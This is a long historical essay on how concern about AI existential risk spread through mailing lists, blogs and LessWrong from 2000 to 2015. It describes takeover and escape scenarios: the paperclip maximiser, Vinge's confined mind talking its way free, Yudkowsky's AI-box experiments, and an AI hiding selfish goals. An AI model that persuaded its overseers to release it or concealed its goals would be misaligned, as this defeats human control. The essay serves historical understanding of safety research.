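# How concern about AI risk spread through informal networks, 2000 to 2015

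## The worry, the people and the evidence

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that an advanced AI system will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically limit what humanity can become. In 2000, a few hundred people took this risk seriously, and most of them met on internet mailing lists. By the end of 2015, they had been joined by billionaires, Oxford and Cambridge philosophers, leading computer scientists, and founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, two laboratories that set out to build advanced AI.

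The idea spread from the mailing lists to the laboratories through an informal network of people who knew each other from correspondence, friendship, events and patronage, and who mostly did not share an employer or a discipline. Almost no funding programme, academic field or government body existed to spread it. The people who passed the idea along also had a large say in which problems the early field worked on.

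### The core argument

Stripped down, the worry runs like this:

1. People may build a machine that is better than they are at nearly every intellectual task.
2. That machine may improve its own design, or build better successors, much faster than people could.
3. Its goals need not be ours.
4. If they are not, we may get no chance to correct the mistake.

Parts of this worry are old. In 1951, Alan Turing concluded that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). But the version that later writers quote comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called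 the result an "intelligence explosion". His paper is dated 1965, but in a note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he traced it to talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Most people now write "superintelligence" for roughly what Good meant.

Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Each round of redesign might make the machine somewhat better at design but also leave harder problems for the next round. Progress would then accelerate only if skill grew faster than difficulty, and it would slow down if difficulty grew faster, however clever the machine was.

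Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He called the event "the Singularity", a word John von Neumann had used before him, and wondered what the world would look like "a day or two" afterwards. Later debaters called such a sudden transition a hard takeoff. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude, and hardware progress could then level off before anything "woke up".

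Neither man said much about the machine's goals. Good added only that it would be our last necessary invention provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits, but this doesn't explain why it would pursue anything harmful. The explanation came later, most famously from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence that does harm without hatred because its only goal is to make paperclips. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells the example. The machine has a reason to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and to stop anyone interfering, since interference means fewer paperclips. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2000,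 made the same point about the scarce resources that humans need to survive, which an AI might put to other uses.

The paperclip story assumes a machine that relentlessly maximises one quantity. Burden et al. object that people, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, don't obviously behave like that, and they leave open whether a general AI would.

Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that we might not get a second try. In it, you are confined to your house with a narrow data link to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do, so you get about a year of thought for every half minute of theirs. Vinge argued that you would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. He also distrusted rules built into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival,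 and competition would favour the rival. In 2016, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the danger lay in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes them and notes that they credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem in 1960.

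The same premises supported very different advice. Good wanted the machine soon: the first sentence of his paper, which heads organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, makes human survival depend on its "early construction". Vinge thought that laws against it would merely ensure that somebody else got there first, and hoped that people might nudge the starting conditions, perhaps by amplifying human intelligence with networks and better interfaces. Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people. (By the mid-2010s most researchers spoke of "alignment", making a system pursue what its makers or users intend.)

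None of this rested on experiment. The astronomer Martin Rees, in his book *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity with belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. call his scepticism perfectly reasonable, given that the ideas then had no formal framework or observations behind them. Doubters had nothing to measure in I. J. Good's argument, so only long reading or long conversation could persuade them. This probably helps to explain why the argument spread further through friendships and mailing lists than through journals.

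### AI research around 2000

Most AI researchers at the turn of the century were working on much narrower problems. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* recounts that specialised programs had succeeded at chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting, while progress towards human-like intelligence had proved elusive. Each program worked only in its own domain. Enthusiasts had also promised too much, and Vinge himself repeated the complaint that they had been predicting human-level machines for thirty years.

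Even naming the technology was awkward. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book about systems with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He recalls in New Savanna's *A note on AGI as concept and as* (2022) that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, meaning a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can. According to *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024), Legg told the journalist Cade Metz that around 2007 a researcher who talked about general AI could expect colleagues to think him eccentric, or worse.

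Legg and Goertzel both have reason to remember themselves as lonely pioneers, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes that picture. He argues that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI during its first sixty years, and he cites the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. The two accounts are compatible, because a researcher could privately hope to build human-level AI and still find that saying so, let alone worrying about what would happen if it succeeded, did nothing for a career. Those who did worry had few colleagues with whom they could discuss it.

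### Bill Joy's warning

The worry had public attention as early as 2000. That spring, *Wired* magazine ran a cover story by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) was a long warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because computers so clearly lacked the ability to "think". The prospect of human-level computing power by about 2030 changed his mind.

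Joy became alarmed through informal contacts. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil by chance in a hotel bar at a conference, where Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle over whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave him part of an unpublished book. Joy began showing passages to friends, and flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who failed to reassure him by saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

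Joy's argument differed from the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom were developing. He stressed the danger of self-replication, since one robot, microbe or nanoscale machine can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. His case about robots drew on Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist, who expected superior machines to outcompete people for matter and energy until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up certain lines of research altogether. His model was the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and he called for strict inspections and an oath for scientists.

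Responses to Joy's essay came quickly. The novelist Robert Sawyer answered it in Toronto's *Globe and Mail* on 16 March (Sawyer 2015, *Bill Joy, 15 years on*). Brown and Duguid compared it with the nuclear hopes and terrors of the 1950s, when both sides waited for the future to prove them right. By October, Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, was calling Joy the "front man" on the issue. The Extropians were a libertarian-leaning transhumanist movement whose mailing list hosted many early debates on superintelligence. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on their website, accused Joy of "public ignorance" of earlier thinking about future technologies.

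 More exactly, the charge was a "public show of ignorance", and the writer thought relinquishment unrealistic as well.

Joy tried to start a wider discussion. Before writing the essay, he had raised many of the issues twice at Aspen Institute events and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up alongside its work with the Pugwash conferences on arms control. He told Brent Schlender of *Fortune* that trying to turn the essay into a book "sucked up a lot of time" (Schlender 2003, *Joy After Sun*). He wrote two manuscripts and published neither. The first was a wake-up call that he thought the attacks of September 2001 had made redundant, and the second offered prescriptions that did not satisfy him. His opinion piece in the *Washington Post*, which included a short list of proposals, got less notice than he wanted. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) suggested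 to him that a cynic would say the essay had merely "made noise".

Neither interview mentions an institute, a fund or a research group that grew out of the essay. Joy had fame, money and far more readers than any mailing list. But a programmer convinced by the article had nothing to work on, because Joy's advice was to stop. Friendly AI offered such a reader a problem to solve. That is one plausible reason why the smaller group lasted, though the political shock of 2001 makes the comparison less clear.

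### What did not yet exist

Institutions already existed in these years. The Singularity Institute dates from 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, but both were tiny and neither had a recognised discipline around it.

Concern about AI risk first spread without an established research field, large funders, safety teams inside AI laboratories, or interested governments. Burden et al. date the rapid growth of research to after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. *Timeline of AI safety* names two individuals as the key early funders, the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area only in 2016, the same year that OpenAI's safety work picked up pace and the Obama administration began to study AI. Dedicated government institutes followed in 2023.

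### Sources and their biases

The best evidence for who reached whom is archived posts, emails, transcripts and tax filings from the time. For example, Burden et al. cannot say exactly when the Singularity Institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and turned to making it safe, but the institute's tax filings, which *Timeline of AI safety* cites, narrow down the date. Until 2006 the institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2007 it changed the wording.

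Archives are biased too, because they over-represent people who wrote in public. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when he compiled his history, found that subscribers to the Extropian list had agreed to keep its discussions from before 1998 private. Dinners and phone calls left even fewer records. A computer scientist who heard the argument in 2001 and dismissed it as silly probably left none, so the surviving record makes the idea look more persuasive than it was.

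Sworn testimony ranks next. Witnesses risk a perjury charge and face hostile questions, but litigants also want to win their cases. The main example is Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, testified first, and his lawyer told the jury that the defendants "stole a charity", according to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. Both sides had a stake in how the founding was described, since stronger charitable promises would help Musk's claim and weaken OpenAI's defence. The jury rejected the suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict did not establish whether either side remembered 2015 accurately.

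First-hand recollections given outside court deserve less weight. As founders retell their origin stories, a chance meeting comes to seem decisive and other influences drop out. But recollection is often the only evidence of motive. An email can prove that two people met, but usually not why one of them changed his mind. The evidence that one person influenced another is strongest when a record confirms that they met and a participant's later account explains the change of mind.

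Second-hand reporting comes last, partly because several reports can repeat the same source. Goertzel, IBM and *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* all credit Legg with suggesting the term "AGI", but the three accounts may well go back to a single memory. Details also change in retelling. Legum puts Musk's claim at $134 billion and Tabios at $150 billion. On organism.earth, Good's most famous sentence ends at "the last invention that man need ever make", without the condition that the machine be docile, so a reader who knew Good only from that site would miss the worry.

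### Main events

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*.

- **1965:** Good describes the intelligence explosion.
- **March 1993:** Vinge presents his essay on the Singularity.
- **April 2000:** *Wired* publishes Joy's warning.
- **July 2000:** The Singularity Institute begins work.
- **2003:** Bostrom introduces the paperclip example.
- **2005:** The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
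- **November 2006:** The economist Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there later seed the forum LessWrong, which opens in 2009.
- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (Burden et al. give 2012).
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind, and Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
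- **January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brings AI researchers and worriers together in Puerto Rico and issues an open letter.
- **December 2015:** Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI.

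## Mailing lists, 1996 to 2006

Many people who worried about AI in 2000 subscribed to the Extropians list, which the transhumanist Extropy Institute had run since 1991. Subscribers discussed topics from cryonics to anarcho-capitalist ethics. In February 2000 Yudkowsky started SL4, a narrower list about superintelligent AI and what to do about it. On both lists, a subscriber sent a message to one address and a server copied it to everyone else.

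### Who could join

Burch (1998) explained in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* that the Extropians mailing list was at first open only to members of the Extropy Institute and other paying subscribers, most of whom already knew each other. Around 1995 the institute dropped the fee and switched to standard list software, and strangers started to join. Burch, a lawyer and one of the institute's directors, was announcing new rules for the larger group. He banned flame wars and required anyone who complained about a post to certify that they had first tried to settle the matter privately.

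Traffic varied a lot. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded the figures for a quiet spell of less than two weeks, in which 21 people posted 24 messages. During a dispute over membership fees, Crocker (1997), in *Re: New option*, pointed out that he could start another list that night for free, but that "nobody would care". People wanted "the time and attention of a few people", among them Max More, who led the institute, Natasha Vita-More, and the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Robin Hanson, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Wei Dai, and Nick Bostrom, who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also wrote on the list.

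When Maxwell Tabarrok read the archive for *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023), he was repeatedly surprised by how much of the current debate about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996. But he was looking for forerunners, and a list with so much speculation was bound to contain some.

Yudkowsky thought that the Extropians list had too much speculation and too few people who could act on it. In April 1999 he announced a separate list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky 1999), he said that he would approve each member himself and hoped to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". He would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" with a mild interest, because the movement had plenty of intelligent people but little money.

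SL4 followed ten months later. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had invented to measure which ideas about the future "didn't shock you anymore" (Yudkowsky, 2000, *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*). Someone at level two, for example, was supposed to be able to consider galactic exploration without shock. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it was usually for advanced topics rather than going over the basics again. SL4 also had a chat room where, according to its website, a dozen or more people were always present. The Extropy Institute's chat ran on the same machine, and many people used both.

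SL4's regulars were tired of discussing the basics, so the list was useful for working out details but not for raising doubts. A computer scientist who asked why anyone expected superintelligence at all would have been asking about those basics.

### Arguments that got answers

On Extropians, one way to get a serious reply was to put forward a model that others could pick apart. In September 1998 Hanson, then a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, organised a discussion of Vinge's Singularity, and in the course of it he took on an argument from Yudkowsky's website. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years. Once machines as capable as people do the designing, they need two years for the next doubling. But then they think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total time is

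2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so computing power would go to infinity after four years.

Hanson objected that history did not fit the model. The human population had tripled since 1930, but hardware's doubling time had not shrunk to match. He added that nobody would expect chips to improve twice as fast next year if the industry hired twice as many engineers. Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19, replied in under three hours that the calculation was only meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out more important factors, such as improvements in the quality of thought. He also wrote that with a Manhattan Project behind him, and as much computing power as a human brain, he thought he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he didn't see why the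 result should be explosive rather than merely exponential.

The disagreement depended on how much extra progress extra research effort produces, which nobody on the list had measured. Still, a teenager with no degree had got an economist to examine his reasoning line by line, and I. J. Good's argument had rarely received such close criticism. In the posts Hanson preserved from the debate, people argue about how fast the change would come and whether we could understand it, but hardly anyone asks what a superintelligence would want.

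Yudkowsky also drew attention on SL4 with a demonstration of how an AI might escape confinement. Vinge had argued that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out, and sceptics replied that they would refuse to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text conversation while a sceptic played the gatekeeper. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three such "AI box" experiments up to 2005, against Nathan Russell, David McFadzean and Carl Shulman, and all three gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge what had persuaded them. The gatekeepers also came from a small circle that already took the subject seriously. The experiments are weak evidence of how a hostile engineer would behave in a real laboratory, though they do suggest that relying on a gatekeeper to refuse is less safe than it sounds.

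### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The most consequential change of mind on these lists was probably Yudkowsky's. Later accounts include his own retellings, so it helps that some of his posts from 1996 and 1997 are online, even though subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private.

At 17, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later, another subscriber complained that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". In his reply, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Yudkowsky separated the problems people had to solve before the Singularity, such as building AI, from those they could leave until afterwards. The later problems included "Whether the Powers will be ethical",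 where "the Powers" meant the superintelligences, and his answer for the time being was "of course". He wrote, "We should make transhumans ASAP and they'll handle everything else."

The argument for this was that if some things really are worth doing, a mind much cleverer than ours is more likely than we are to find out what they are. So the best thing we can do is build that mind and get out of its way. This assumes that there are moral facts for any sufficiently clever mind to discover, and that a mind which discovered them would care about them. Yudkowsky did not yet question either assumption.

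Yudkowsky held to this view for several years. The charter of his 1999 list barred discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle and, with small exceptions, of "philosophy, ethics, and morality". On New Year's Day 2000 he posted *The Plan to Singularity* to several lists. By September he had marked large parts of it obsolete. In an added note, he attributed this mostly to a better understanding of "seed AI", a program built to improve itself. He now thought seed AI might take fewer resources than he had expected.

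On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel. Atkins and Stoeckel, who had met through the Extropians list and later married, provided the money. Yudkowsky had found his first patrons through a mailing list, fifteen months after advertising for tycoons. According to Timelines, the institute began to accept donations only in April 2001, after obtaining tax-exempt status, so in its first months it probably depended entirely on the Atkinses.

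The institute's founders wanted to build a self-improving AI that would also be "Friendly", not to slow anything down. In 2001 the institute launched its own programming language, Flare, to help with this, but cancelled it in 2003. Subscribers to Extropians challenged the plan almost at once. Eugene Leitl, who was more interested in molecular circuitry, asked Atkins and Yudkowsky to reassess whether they would "wind up with" what they were trying to build, especially if they used evolutionary algorithms. Atkins replied that the institute had no plans to use them. In the same exchange, reproduced in Atkins (2000), *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Leitl said that the debate had changed his own mind too. He now favoured a temporary halt to some AI research, "a position I formerly wouldn't dream to hold". This is about as direct a record of persuasion by email as the archives are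 likely to contain.

The institute's early texts gave increasing space to the problem of goals. *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky first published in 1998 and rewrote in 2000, is mainly about how to build a mind. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (October 2000), he still referred to Friendly AI as a "not-yet-published" section of it. By April 2001 the section had become a separate document, *Creating Friendly AI*, which runs to more than 270 pages in its later typeset edition.

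In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky argued against expecting an AI to have human motives. People resent their masters and look after themselves because they evolved to, and an AI would not rebel just because a human in its position would. By the same reasoning, it would not be kind unless somebody designed it to be. His proposed design made the AI uncertain about its own goals. It would treat what the programmers had written as evidence of what they had meant, and so treat their corrections as useful information rather than obstacles. Alignment researchers returned to versions of this idea in the 2010s. The difficulty is that the AI must already interpret the programmers' intentions correctly, and must keep trying to do so while it rewrites itself.

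Yudkowsky later said that even at this stage he had not admitted being wrong. He thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case there was no objective meaning for the superintelligence to find. This let him concede a 10 per cent chance of error, then 20 per cent, without having to give up the whole position at once.

Yudkowsky changed his mind when he stopped thinking of intelligence as something like wisdom. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he identifies the moment he fully understood the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Natural selection, for example, produced eyes and wings without wanting anything and without regard for the animals that suffered along the way. A more powerful process is better at hitting its target, but its power doesn't determine the target. A superintelligence might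 therefore understand human morality perfectly and still have no reason to act on it. He went back to the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, asked what they would have done, and concluded that he could have destroyed the world.

When did this happen? He places the realisation in late 2002, but a page on LessWrong that he edited, Yudkowsky and Ruby's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. He also warned that others had already corrected his memory once, and that he was not sure "what order they happened in, let alone what year". One reader who had followed him at the time thought that most of the change came about a year earlier than he remembered, and recalled feeling relieved when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. I would expect that from an outsider — no,

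 from anyone who could see only what he published, since the texts changed before his private convictions did. The archives can't settle it, partly because the two public collections of Extropians posts have a gap of about a year and a half between them, as a commenter on *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* noticed.

If a superintelligence will not find the right goals by itself, someone has to choose them, and Yudkowsky did not trust programmers, including himself, to do it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. This left much of the problem unsolved, because nobody knew how to compute such a thing, and people's wishes might not converge however long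 they reflected. Yudkowsky had almost completely reversed his position of 1996, when he left the question of goals for the Powers to answer. He now thought it needed an answer before anyone switched the machine on.

### Goertzel's company and Shane Legg

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, may have been the most important person to hear Yudkowsky's ideas, though he may not have posted regularly on either list. Legg worked at Intelligenesis, also known as Webmind, a New York company where Ben Goertzel was trying to build a general AI. He encountered the idea of dangerous superintelligence through a talk Yudkowsky gave there in 2000.

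In October 2000 Atkins told the Extropians list that Yudkowsky was "working on" Goertzel. Goertzel had written on SL4 that he worried more about evil humans than about an AI turning evil for reasons of its own. He had no big concerns about the latter, because an AI would grow up serving people and not fighting predators. His company planned to make its programs happier when those around them were happy, but he saw that a single selfish program could exploit a community of compassionate ones. The others might shun it, but it could learn to hide its selfishness.

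Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. Goertzel expected slow improvement within a human economy, which would leave time to notice mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that the change would be very fast (a "hard takeoff"), or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for that case. The second argument is better because it requires only a reasonable chance of a hard takeoff. Goertzel moved some way toward Yudkowsky's position. He praised *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. In *Novamente goal system* (2002), he posted a draft section on Friendly AI for a book about his next system, after Yudkowsky had asked about the system's goals. But in May 2003 he still described hard versus soft takeoff as the key division on the list.

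The talk seems to have had more effect on Legg than on his boss, Goertzel. The account of Legg's first contact with the idea comes from later recollection, and the talk may have introduced him to it without convincing him. The archived posts do confirm that Yudkowsky and Goertzel were in close touch that year. The term AGI came from the same circle, when Legg suggested it to Goertzel.

### Who did not reply

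Established researchers were harder to reach. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, attended Yudkowsky's talk on Friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, in 2000. Yudkowsky reported that Minsky did not seem interested in discussing the matter with anyone, and added, "I've written him off unless something new pops up." Yet by Yudkowsky's own account, Minsky had suggested that an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interference. This is very close to the paperclip story that Bostrom published three years later. Yudkowsky dismissed Minsky for not accepting the whole argument, although Minsky already accepted an important part of it.

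Yudkowsky was no more patient with Ray Kurzweil, who did far more than anyone on the lists to make the Singularity famous. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), he complained that whenever he suggested people might influence the Singularity, not just predict it, Kurzweil responded with "blank incomprehension".

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was one academic who did argue back. He held that machines would have to learn intelligent behaviour, through something like the reinforcement learning of human brains, and could not simply be programmed with it. An SL4 subscriber called this "nonsensical" on several levels. Hibbard was not subscribed himself, so in *Re: New Singularity-relevant book* (2002) he asked Goertzel to forward his answer if the list rejected it. Today's leading AI systems get their abilities from training, so Hibbard's view on this point has held up better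 than his critic's. He responded again in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), but most of his colleagues had little reason to join him. They would get no academic credit for a reply on SL4, and writing a good one required reading hundreds of self-published pages that contained no experiments.

Even sympathetic readers often stayed unconvinced. In January 2026, More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to debate AI again. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who sides with the transhumanists, describes them as still deeply divided. More stressed the danger of doing without AGI, since everyone alive is dying of old age. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip example himself. Mailing list conversations create this kind of uncertainty because an idea can pass through several people before one of them puts it in a paper.

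By 2003 Yudkowsky saw that the lists were not bringing him the people he needed. That April he told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about how to think rationally.

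## Blogs and the recruitment of a community, 2006 to 2013

Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 to discuss errors in human judgement, and he and Yudkowsky became its main contributors. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky had wanted to write a book about rational thinking, but he wrote blog posts instead. For long stretches he posted almost every day, on cognitive biases, probability, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. His readers came to call these essays the Sequences.

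Yudkowsky meant to turn his blog posts into a book. In *Penguicon & Blook* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he planned to finish the material on rationality, then perhaps spend a month or two on transhumanism if readers really wanted it. He set himself a deadline of August 2008. The collected essays came out as an e-book in 2015.

### Why Yudkowsky changed the subject

Yudkowsky explained his change of strategy in *and say no more of it* (Yudkowsky, 2009), posted shortly before LessWrong opened. He had spent years trying to launch a Singularity movement directly, but "it just wasn't getting traction". His new plan was to "produce rationalists" first and then try to recruit some of them.

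Part of the trouble was that the argument for Friendly AI relied on ideas that listeners lacked. Yudkowsky told an interviewer in 2011 that AI research could not compete with a charity for sick kittens unless the audience knew about ideas such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to pay about as much to save two thousand birds as two hundred thousand. Someone who reasons that way will not care much more about human extinction than about a smaller disaster.

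Friendly AI also gave most supporters nothing to do. The institute had to find and pay theorists, who had to work out how to build such a machine before anyone could build it. Handing out flyers was so far removed from this work that it seemed pointless. Yudkowsky compared the volunteer with a lawyer who works for an hour in a soup kitchen, when an extra hour at the law firm would pay for five people to work there. The hour is inefficient, but it keeps the lawyer involved and makes a real donation more likely later. Supporters of human rationality could do plenty of work like that, such as running events, writing to newspapers or getting schools to teach about biases.

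Yudkowsky had an ulterior motive for writing about rationality, and he told the people he hoped to recruit about it. He also thought the recruitment would fail unless he cared about rationality for its own sake and accepted that many of the rationalists he produced would never join him.

### From readers to participants

LessWrong opened in early 2009, with Yudkowsky's essays as its founding texts. Readers could now write their own posts and vote each other's posts and comments up or down. Yudkowsky hoped voting would restrain recruiters, since readers could vote down anyone who kept steering conversations towards a favourite cause. At his request, the site also banned discussion of Friendly AI and the Singularity for its first two months.

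Readers disagreed. One, who had arrived only two months earlier and had come for the AI, begged him to bring it back. Another thought self-improving AI already got too much advertising, and would have preferred that newcomers hear of it only through "more well-informed friends". A later commenter pointed out that LessWrong's users had varied interests, but that the Singularity Institute was still the only organised cause there, although Yudkowsky had repeatedly invited others.

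Readers of Overcoming Bias had started to meet in person before LessWrong existed. Zack Davis, a long-time reader, went to a meetup after the Singularity Institute's 2008 conference in San Jose. He met Michael Vassar there, who soon became the institute's president. More meetups followed in other cities. From 2010, Yudkowsky also attracted readers with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry is a scientist as well as a wizard.

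*Come With Us If You Want to Live*, the journalist Sam Frank's article for *Harper's* magazine (Frank, 2015), reported the results of a 2013 survey of LessWrong's readers. Of the 1,636 people who answered, a quarter had found the site through the Harry Potter story. The respondents' average age was 27, and nearly nine in ten were men. When asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill at least 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, they chose unfriendly AI third most often, after an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse. If each person picked one answer, no more than a third can have picked AI. The share among all readers may well have been lower, because people who fill in a long survey are probably more committed than the average reader. Seven years of essays had produced a readership that took AI seriously as one danger among several, and a much smaller group that put it first.

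The institute brought members of that smaller group to live and work together. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Anna Salamon asked anyone interested to send a quick email. The institute offered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other stipend. Fellows stayed for one to three months, and some helped write the working papers the institute released between 2009 and 2011. The terms suited students and people between jobs, but would have been hard to accept for anyone with a family to support. The visits also let the institute see how people worked before it hired them.

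Some readers moved into paid work. Luke Muehlhauser, a research fellow, took over from Vassar as head of the institute in 2011. Vassar later founded MetaMed, a medical research company, with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, who had also been a reader. According to Frank, MetaMed's staff included young people who had learned to argue on LessWrong. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a sister organisation of the institute, taught the same habits of thought in paid long-weekend workshops. In 2012 the institute's annual revenue passed $1 million for the first time.

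The essays' reach into technology companies is harder to establish. According to one story, Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, ran a LessWrong reading group while he worked at the payments company Stripe. No record from the time has surfaced to support the story, so it is weak evidence.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky, the two main writers on Overcoming Bias, spent several weeks in late 2008 debating hard takeoff, the claim that mattered most to Yudkowsky, who liked to call it "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts together with a live debate the two held in 2011. Hanson accepted that machines would one day far surpass people, and that the world economy might then grow much faster, but he doubted that a single project could start in obscurity and outgrow everybody else.

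Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant insights are rarely enough, because good tools also need thousands of small improvements. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a small team can't produce them alone.

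Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't change the engineer's brain. An AI could add hardware to its own mind and redesign the software, and the improved mind would then do the next redesign. His main evidence was the human brain, which evolution made by modifying an ape's brain without foresight, and which let humans take over the planet. He saw no reason why improvement should get harder just above the human level, since human thinking has so many visible flaws to fix.

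Hanson explained the gap between humans and apes differently. Once people had language, they could pass on what they learned, and knowledge built up over generations. Chimpanzees never accumulated enough culture to benefit in this way. If so, the human advantage came mostly from sharing discoveries, which favours large communities over lone geniuses. On the visible flaws, Hanson replied that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

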